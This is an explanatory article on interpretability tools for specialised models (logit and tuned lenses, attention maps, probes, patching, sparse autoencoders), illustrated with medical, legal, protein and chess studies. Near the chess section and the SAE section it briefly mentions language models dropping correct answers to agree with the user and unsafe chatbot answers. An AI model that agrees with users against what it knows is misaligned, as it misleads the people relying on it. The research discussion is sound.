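# Locating and changing features inside specialised language models: the logit lens, activation patching and sparse autoencoders

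## Specialised models and the parts inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained neural network compute. It began with image-recognition networks and later extended to language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides its methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something inside it and record the effect. Researchers now apply both kinds to models of medicine, law, proteins, genomes and other specialised fields, often with three tools. The logit lens shows which output scores highest partway through a model's layers. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a different input and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites internal values as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned list.

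Specialised fields appeal to researchers partly because experts have already catalogued many of the concepts that a model's internal patterns might represent. In a general chatbot, by contrast, whether a pattern represents sarcasm is largely a matter of opinion. Biologists maintain Swiss-Prot, a curated database that marks the binding sites, motifs and functional regions of known proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared the patterns inside a protein model with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Medicine has the Unified Medical Language System, a merged vocabulary whose definitions *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) used to test models on clinical terms. These catalogues have gaps. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than a fifth of the patterns that *InterPLM* extracted, and an unmatched pattern could be a discovery or an artefact.

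Researchers also study specialised models because their mistakes can do harm. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that recommends an unsafe drug. A doctor would want to know whether the model overlooked an allergy in the prompt or followed a false association from its training data. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice malfunctions, as *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes.

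### Three kinds of specialised model

Phrases like "medical model" and "protein model" cover three different situations, and a finding from one does not automatically carry over to another.

Some studies give a general model a domain task. Basu and colleagues gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose chat model from Alibaba, without first giving it any medical training, and checked whether its replies flagged the 144 hazardous cases. A component that matters for triage in such a model may handle language in general, and matter just as much for non-medical text such as a complaint about a late parcel.

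Other studies start from a text model trained further on domain text. According to *MedLLM* (2026), this is the dominant way to build medical language models. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took ModernBERT, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens, and trained it further on 8.3 million US court opinions. The smaller version's score for sorting Supreme Court opinions by issue rose from 65.3 to 67.5, but accuracy at filling in terms from the European Court of Human Rights fell. Such models are useful for interpretability because the original and the further-trained version have the same architecture, so researchers can compare them part by part. Specialised training does not guarantee greater skill, though. Keng and Sun found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the general version on both of their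 jargon tests.

Protein and DNA models are further from ordinary language models, because they are trained from scratch on sequences that contain no words. Meta trained its ESM-2 family of protein models on about 65 million protein sequences, according to *The Historical Evolution and Significance of Multiple Sequence Alignment*. The tokens are amino acids, and the models learned to fill in hidden ones. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two later relatives, ESM-3 and ESM-C, on proteins in which a segment occurs twice. In one example, the first copy is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG, with one amino acid hidden, and the second is KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, which supplies the missing letter, V for valine. Protein and DNA models have no general-language ancestor to serve as a baseline, and interpreting their outputs requires some knowledge of biology.

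Stammbach and Henderson also trained the ModernBERT architecture from scratch on court opinions alone, and the results fit the division badly. The smaller version of this model scored 63.4 at sorting opinions, below even the general model, but it beat the further-trained model of the same size at retrieving legal passages.

### One input through a transformer

All the models named so far are transformers, a type of network built from repeated layers. One of Keng and Sun's inputs to Llama-3.1-8B combines a clinical note containing the word *hydromyelia* (a widening of the canal inside the spinal cord) with the question of whether the word is jargon in that context. The permitted answers are A for jargon and B for non-jargon.

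A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word usually becomes several tokens. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice.

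In each layer, 32 attention heads act first, moving information between positions. For a given position, a head weights that position and the earlier ones by how well a "query" vector from the current position matches the "key" vector from each. The head then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from the same positions, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. A head could therefore carry something about *hydromyelia* to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In ModernBERT and the ESM models, the weights also cover later positions, since a hidden token has context on both sides.

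The multilayer perceptron (MLP) comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes those through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, the model takes the stream at the final position and, for each token in its vocabulary, multiplies it entry by entry with that token's stored vector and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

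What makes this design convenient to take apart is that the layers only ever add to the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding (the starting vector) and the outputs of all the previous layers. The final comparison is linear, so the score splits along the same lines:

logit(A) = u·x₀ + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ

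Here u is the stored vector for answer A, x₀ is the starting vector, and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at the final position. Doing the same for B and subtracting gives each component's share of the logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's logit exceeds B's by 1.5, which gives A a probability of about 82% if those are the only two options. One head might contribute +2.0, one MLP −0.8, and everything else together +0.3. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

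The model rescales the stream just before the output step, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up exactly only if the analyst holds that factor at its value for the given input. A bigger limitation is that the sum records only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may write something that an MLP in layer 20 turns into the answer, and the sum then attributes the whole contribution to the MLP. When Keng and Sun tested components one at a time on choosing a term's correct definition, those that did well were in layers 17 to 31, and the lower layers scored close to zero. This result locates the parts that write the answer, but the lower layers may still have done much of the interpretation of the term.

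### Superposition and directions

Heads and MLPs are coarse units. Looking for a single neuron that responds to a narrower concept, such as "zinc-binding site" or "drug allergy", often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

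The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, such as up on the third, down on the fortieth and slightly up on the rest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

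Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so one feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at roughly a third of full strength. A threshold can filter out small false readings as long as few features are present together, which is why the arrangement works well only for rare features. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Features for rare diseases and obscure legal doctrines might be especially likely to share space, but this is an extrapolation, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

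Simon and Zou studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein model, with 320 numbers per position. In any one layer, at most 46 of those numbers clearly matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and the matches covered 15 concepts. An SAE with over 10,000 directions yielded up to 2,548 matches per layer, covering 143 concepts. Simon and Zou read this as a sign of superposition, and it may well be one, but the raw counts exaggerate the contrast. About 14% of the original numbers matched a concept, against about 24% of the SAE's directions. The result could also arise because the 320 numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, and those coordinates are arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues had pointed out in 2021. Rotating them all and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave every output unchanged. Meaningful directions would therefore not line up with the coordinates even in a model with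 no superposition.

On either explanation, researchers have to look for directions. They can do this without labels, by training an SAE to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, or with labels, by training a probe.

### Probes, and what a good score means

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the probe predicts that the property is present. The weights form a direction in the space of activations.

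Basu and colleagues trained probes at each of Qwen's 28 layers to predict whether physicians had judged a patient case hazardous. The input for each case was the layer's internal vectors, averaged over all token positions. They scored the probes on cases held back from training, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best layer reached 0.982, so its probe ranked about 98 in 100 of these pairs correctly.

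Qwen's own replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Basu and colleagues subtract this percentage from the AUC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. There probably is a gap, but the two figures measure different things. The AUC measures ranking without a cut-off, while the 45% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, as judged by a list of keywords in the replies.

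The probe's AUC of 0.982 may also partly reflect where the cases came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the research, whereas 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only the source of each case, with no medical knowledge, would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better, so it must have picked up something else as well, but it is hard to say how much of its performance reflects medical content.

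Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, under which activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry for its task. In some protein models, up to 63% of an attention head's strongest weights connect amino acids that sit close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models* cautions that this correlation does not prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions.

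A third question is whether the model is right about the world. The surgeon may read the allergy note and act on it even though it belongs to another patient. Metzger and colleagues note that SAE features can put a medical recommendation in context but cannot establish that it is correct or safe. That requires evidence from outside the model, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory measurement.

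### Necessary and sufficient components

To learn whether a model uses something, researchers interfere with it. They describe the results in terms of necessity and sufficiency, which an electric torch can illustrate. Removing the battery turns the light off, so the battery is necessary. Putting it back turns the light on again, so restoring the battery is sufficient. Both conclusions depend on the rest of the torch. Restoring the battery is sufficient only because the bulb and switch already work. If the torch has a spare battery that cuts in automatically, the light stays on when the main one is removed, even though the main one had been supplying all the current.

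A component of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages that behaviour in the setting tested, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back in that setting. Removing a component is called ablation, and activation patching can restore one. A circuit, which is a connected subset of components, can also be necessary or sufficient.

A circuit in a real network rarely recovers all or none of the model's performance, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Pomerants and colleagues ran their protein models with only the circuit working normally, while every other component took its values from an altered protein. They set the score with every component on altered values to 0 and the intact model's score to 1, and called a circuit sufficient if it scored above 0.85. In ESM-3, about 14% of the components were enough for exact repeats and about 17% for repeats with mutations.

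## Reading layers and attention without changing the model

The least invasive way to study a model is to run it normally and look at the values it computes along the way. The logit lens converts the residual stream at layers before the last into token scores. Attention maps show which positions each attention head draws on. Like probes, both methods can reveal patterns that the model doesn't use.

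### The logit lens

To apply the logit lens, a researcher saves the stream vector hₗ after an earlier layer l, puts it through the model's final normalisation (the rescaling step just before the output), and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which holds the stored vectors of all the tokens:

logits at layer l = W · norm(hₗ)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that applying the logit lens at layer l gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added zero to the stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

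In a toy model with two tokens, token A has the stored vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), so, ignoring normalisation, each token's logit is one of the two numbers in the stream. After layer 1 the stream is (1.0, 1.5), and the lens gives a logit difference, A minus B, of −0.5. Layer 2 adds (1.5, 0), which makes the stream (2.5, 1.5) and the difference 1.0. Token A now has the higher logit, and direct logit attribution assigns the whole change of 1.5 to layer 2. The lens gives the running total after each layer, while direct logit attribution gives the amount each layer adds.

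With normalisation, the change in the lens reading across a layer can differ from that layer's direct logit attribution. Suppose the final step divides the stream by the root mean square of its numbers, which is about 1.27 after layer 1 and 2.06 after layer 2. The lens readings become −0.39 and 0.49, a change of 0.88. Direct logit attribution divides every layer's contribution by the final value, 2.06, so layer 2 gets only 0.73.

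Neither method captures indirect effects. Suppose the toy stream starts at (1.0, 0), layer 1 adds (0, 1.5), and layer 2 adds 1.5 to the first number only when the second is above 1. Attribution gives layer 1 a share of −1.5, which suggests that removing it would raise the final difference to 2.5. But without layer 1, layer 2 would add nothing, so the difference would stay at 1.0.

The lens can also describe a state only in the model's own tokens, and every sense of a word shares one stored vector. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the general model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect", but that number alone does not show which sense of "bug" is responsible. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix and used it to split this score into features, the largest of which concerned software defects.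 Clinical notes have the same problem with "discharge", which can mean a fluid or a patient going home. A term like *hydromyelia*, which usually spans several tokens, has no single row for the lens to score. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of amino acids, so the lens can show that a layer favours valine, but there is no token for "binding site".

### When layers use different coordinates

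The logit lens assumes that a number in the stream means the same thing in a middle layer as at the end. This holds reasonably well for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails for several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits.

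In the toy model, these readings can mislead in two ways. Suppose the model stores the evidence for A in the second number and the evidence for B in the first after layer 1, and layer 2 always swaps them. The state (1.0, 1.5) then means that A is ahead, but the lens shows B ahead. Alternatively, suppose layer 2 adds (1.5, 0) whatever the input. The lens at layer 1 then underrates A by 1.5 every time, and direct logit attribution credits layer 2 with a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

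Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both errors. For each layer it learns a matrix Mₗ and a constant vector bₗ, and applies the ordinary lens to the translated state:

tuned lens at layer l = W · norm(Mₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only Mₗ and bₗ, so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible on a sample of text. In the toy model, training would set Mₗ to the swap and bₗ to the constant 1.5. The tuned lens was less biased than the plain one in GPT-Neo-2.7B and predicted the next token better across the models tested. Early layers remain hard to interpret, though. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominate these layers' predictions even through a tuned lens. A drug name may therefore be missing from an early layer's top predictions simply because it is rare.

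Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, takes another route. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives how much one number in the final layer's stream changes when one number at layer l changes slightly. The method computes these tables for a thousand varied prompts, covering the effect of each position on itself and on all later positions, and averages them into a single matrix Jₗ:

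Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

In the toy model, Jₗ would recover the swap but miss the constant, because adding a constant does not change a derivative. The more important difference is that a tuned lens estimates the next token, whereas a Jacobian lens lists words that the current state tends to make the model produce now or later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, received a raw protein sequence, and the Jacobian lens showed the protein's biological function at intermediate layers. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the standard version handles only single-token words.

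### Which text to fit a lens on

Both corrections depend on a sample of text, and researchers often use general text even when the model is specialised. He et al. tested how much the choice of text matters by fitting lenses for the same model on different languages and applying them to identical internal states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the English and German lenses differed on up to 87% of prompts.

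Much of this was a difference in wording. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same underlying feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for 81% of prompts. Lenses fitted on web text and on court opinions might likewise produce different words for the same legal idea, although He and colleagues compared languages, not subject areas. This possibility is a reason to distrust any conclusion that rests on one particular word.

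A lens made for the original model may still fit a fine-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat assistant fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on one set of conversations there was no significant difference. This is encouraging for light fine-tuning, but Vicuna is a general assistant, and long training on pathology reports or patents could move the model's internal coordinates further.

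Reusing one lens does ensure that changes in the readings don't come from differences between lenses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a Jacobian lens, fitted on 616 short passages of generic text, to the base version of Olmo 3 7B and to three further-trained versions. A change seen through a shared lens might still come from a shift in coordinates that leaves the content intact. Fitting a separate lens for each model as well, and keeping only the changes that appear with both methods, would guard against both errors, but it takes a lot of computation. According to *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), fitting a Jacobian lens takes about one backward pass, the computation that yields derivatives, per stream dimension per prompt. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B and a thousand prompts, that is about four million passes.

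Protein models need a lens fitted on proteins. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses trained on protein sequences to the ESM-2 family. The predictions moved slowly towards the final output from layer to layer, and agreement on the top amino acid rose towards the end. They conclude that later layers mainly adjust confidence and seldom change the predicted amino acid. Their curves only partly support this, because in the larger models agreement with the final choice rose most in the last few layers, so those layers must still change the top prediction at many positions.

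### Chess solutions that later layers override

Researchers have applied the logit lens to specialised tasks such as clinical triage, but chess has an advantage as a test case because a puzzle can have one clearly best move. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that learns by playing against itself. It proposes moves using a transformer that is not a language model. The transformer's 64 tokens are the squares of the board, and it outputs a probability for each legal move.

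Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first had to adapt the lens to Leela. Most current language models normalise a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP block, which leaves the stream itself a plain sum. Leela normalises the stream itself after each addition, so a vector taken from a middle layer has not gone through the later rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the output of every later block to zero but kept the later normalisations, without their constant offsets. They then passed the resulting vectors for all 64 squares through the network's move-choosing output.

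Chess games between players using moves read from different layers tested whether the readings were meaningful. Moves read after the first of the 15 layers earned an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 609. Ratings levelled off at around 1,000 in the middle layers, then rose to 1,670 at the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the full network.

On individual puzzles, though, later layers sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some intermediate layer solves it but the final output does not. Among puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead, they found 8,648 forgotten ones, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. For the forgotten set, they also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct preceding moves had been played.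 This excludes puzzles where a layer happened to find the first move but the network could not find the moves that follow.

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Leela's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen move in 97% of forgotten puzzles. In 63% the solution survives the last attention block, so the final MLP alone removes it. The training objective does not explain the errors, because the search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it.

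They suspected that late layers carry a preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these. To test this, they went beyond reading the network and steered it by adding, at the penultimate layer, a direction that reduces its emphasis on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

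The result is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it does not show that steering only recovers suppressed solutions. With the same change, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may have solved some of the forgotten puzzles anew too. Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on only one network, used an older engine's hand-written measures of safety as stand-ins for Leela's own, and do not know how the network implements the preference for caution.

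The study also shows a drawback of the tuned lens. It is trained to match the final output, so it tends to hide the disagreements that revealed the forgotten puzzles. A researcher looking for answers that a model finds and then drops may do better with the cruder logit lens. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar cases in language models, where correct answers appear in middle layers but are lost when the model follows false examples in the prompt or agrees with the user.

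### Attention maps

An attention map is a table that shows, for one head and one input, how much weight each position gives to every other. Each row adds up to 1. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), the best-known use of such maps in biology, found that up to 63% of a head's strongest weights connect amino acids in contact.

Vig and colleagues studied five protein models trained on sequences without any structural data. They counted only attention weights above 0.3 as strong and compared them with known protein structures. Two amino acids were in contact if they lay within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. The best head of one model placed 63% of its strong weights on pairs in contact, and the best heads of the other four placed between 44.5% and 58.5% there. These heads were picked from many (480 in the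 top-scoring model), but Vig and colleagues corrected for the number of heads and checked the results against shuffled weights. Another head put 64% of its strong weights on sites that cells modify chemically after building the protein, although these sites make up only 0.8% of positions.

It was striking at the time that models had learned so much about folding from sequences alone, and researchers have since read attention in similar ways in single-cell models, which train on gene activity. Vig and colleagues described their analyses as "purely associative". Attention weights also do not measure how much information a head moves, because the value vectors they multiply differ in length. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4.

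In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) tested how well the contact finding holds up on unfamiliar proteins. Thorstenson ranked the heads of several protein models on ten proteins of known structure, then averaged the maps of the ten best heads. The rival method, the Categorical Jacobian, replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 others and records how the predictions at other positions change. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that takes 5,700 extra runs of the model, while the attention method needs one.

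Thorstenson scored both methods on pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of length L, the score is the share of true contacts among the L/2 pairs that a method ranks highest. To avoid proteins that the models might have been trained on, Thorstenson started with 553 whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data was released and removed any with a close relative in a large sequence database, which left 56. Of these, 39 were long enough, and Thorstenson used ten to choose heads and the other 29 for evaluation. On those 29, averaging ten heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 0.459, the single best head 0.396 and the Categorical Jacobian 0.369.

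On an older benchmark without this filter, the Categorical Jacobian had scored 0.733. Both it and the attention method lost 30 to 36 percentage points on the filtered set. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of familiar proteins, because the newer proteins may also be harder. The two benchmarks also measure contacts between different atoms, so their absolute scores are less comparable. The drop is still large enough to matter for interpretability, because a head that seems to track folding in general may be tracking it best in protein families the model already knows. The 2020 percentages may have the same problem, since those models were trained on 31 million to 2.1 billion natural sequences.

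The finding also holds for only some kinds of protein model. In ProGen2, which reads a sequence from left to right, the average of ten heads scored only 0.112 on the older benchmark, and a version of the Categorical Jacobian adapted to such models did no better. ProGen2 might lack the information or hold it in a form that neither method detects, and the maps do not show which.

### Readable words and used words

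In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) measured the gap between what a lens shows and what a model uses. They gave Gemma-3-4B, a general chat model from Google, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to link Dallas to Texas, then Texas to Austin. Across 25 such questions that it answered correctly, the Jacobian lens typically had the state among its top five words at the city's position from layer 7 of 34, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. In the Dallas example, Texas also appeared at the last position of the prompt from layer 23, just before Austin.

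The lens shows the same word at the city's position and at the last position, but replacing the state's direction affected the answer much more often at the city's position. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped in another state's direction there, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. The same replacement at the last position worked in at most 8%.

They also found the opposite error, in which the lens misses a word the model is using. In prompts asking for the antonym of a word, the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position in an early layer, and words with many dictionary senses ranked lowest. Yet replacing the whole vector at that position with one from a prompt about a different word changed the answer in 80% of cases. These results come from one small model and short prompts, but they show that a word's rank in the lens output is not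 enough to tell whether the model uses it. In a medical model, "allergy" could top the list at every layer without affecting the prescription, or determine the prescription without ever appearing in the list.

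## Matching sparse autoencoder features to expert labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions from a large sample of activations, so unlike a lens, it is not limited to the model's own tokens. The directions have no names, so researchers look for ones that switch on where experts have marked a known concept, such as a binding site in a protein, a type of fact in a lawsuit or viral DNA in a bacterial genome.

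### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one feature. The encoder multiplies the row entry by entry with x, adds up the products and adds that feature's constant from b. The function σ then sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength f and adds the results to a constant vector c, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation:

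x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts both parts on millions of activations to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths, which are never negative. It favours descriptions that use few features, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, used an L1 penalty on Pythia-70M, a small general model.

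Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from the first two, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with strength 2. The penalty is 2.8λ in the first case and 2λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. If λ is 0.4, the total loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 1.8, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

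The choice of σ also affects which features stay on and how strong they are. In the same example, an encoder whose rows equal the three directions would compute 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which leaves all three features on. The simplest σ, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Adding a constant of −1.7 to each value makes ReLU switch off the first two features, but it also cuts the third to 0.3, and training can only partly offset this with larger encoder weights. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 the third feature stays at 2.0. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets only the values below it to zero, so a threshold of 1.7 also leaves the third feature at 2.0.

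TopK needs no penalty, because k already limits the number of active features. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. With JumpReLU, researchers usually penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, which removes the incentive to shrink those strengths. Because the number of active features changes only in jumps, it has no useful derivative, so training uses an approximate one near each threshold.

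### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, and a label match applies only to the part it does rebuild. One common measure of reconstruction is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. Another is the loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts when researchers replace its activations with the copy, on a scale where 100% matches the original activations and 0% matches replacing them with zeros. A bigger dictionary generally reduces the error, but it takes more compute to train and may split one concept among several narrow features.

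An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

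An SAE may lack features for specialised concepts, such as a rare disease or an obscure legal doctrine, because they seldom appear in general text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general model made by Anthropic. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

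### General and domain-trained SAEs

O'Neill and colleagues' remedy is to train the SAE on text from one field and leave the model unchanged. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the layer-20 activations of two general models from Google's Gemma-2 family, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad text for the same models. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance and recovered more of the loss.

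O'Neill and colleagues also found that a linear formula could predict Gemma Scope's errors from the original activations more accurately than it could predict those of the medical SAEs. Linearly predictable errors probably contain directions that a better dictionary would have included, so this result suggests that general training had left out more medical structure that an SAE could in principle capture.

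The listed features also look more medical. The medical SAE's include one for infectious mononucleosis and one for the hair cells of the inner ear, while Gemma Scope's include features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". But these lists are selections, and the medical one also contains a feature for the string "lapse", which responds to both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed womb. About 94% of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, so the SAE may have specialised in exam questions as much as in medicine, and hospital notes would be a harder test.

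A domain-trained SAE can also miss features. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general web-style text had no features for refusing a request, whereas SAEs trained on chat data did. An SAE trained only on exam questions could likewise lack features for refusal or for a tendency to agree with the user, either of which might explain a medical chatbot's unsafe answer. It is also unclear how narrow the domain should be. In *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion* (2025), the same three researchers ask whether "medicine" is narrow enough or whether cardiology and oncology need separate SAEs.

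There is some evidence that features learned on one medical collection carry over to others. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied search systems in which an embedding model turns each text into a single vector and the system returns the documents whose vectors best match the question's. They trained TopK SAEs on vectors from one medical collection, with an extra loss term to bring the features of each question closer to those of its relevant documents, and tested them on five other collections. The sparse versions lost less accuracy on the new collections than versions trained in the same way without the sparsity limit, especially when the new collection was very different from the original. The descriptions of the features also carried over.

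Even so, a feature's name can be wrong. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", the strongest features were "quality of life" (0.58) and "kidney stones" (0.50), but one named "pandemic impact" was also active (0.23). That feature may respond to the effects of illness on people's lives in general, and may have got its name because many of the examples that activated it most strongly were about a pandemic.

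### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

Proteins allow a more systematic check because the Swiss-Prot database labels particular amino acids with concepts. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, using activations from five million proteins. They gave each SAE 10,240 features, or 32 for each number in an activation, and then compared every feature with the Swiss-Prot concepts.

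The comparison uses an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the positions where a feature is on that lie inside the concept. Recall is normally the share of the concept's positions where the feature is on. F1 is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall counted per amino acid is misleadingly low for some very specific features. One of Simon and Zou's features activates at only two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are regions hundreds of amino acids long in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It found all 45 such domains in the test set with perfect precision, but it marked so few of their amino acids that its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid but counted recall per domain, so that one correct position is enough for a domain to count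 as found. The feature's recall and F1 are then both 1.

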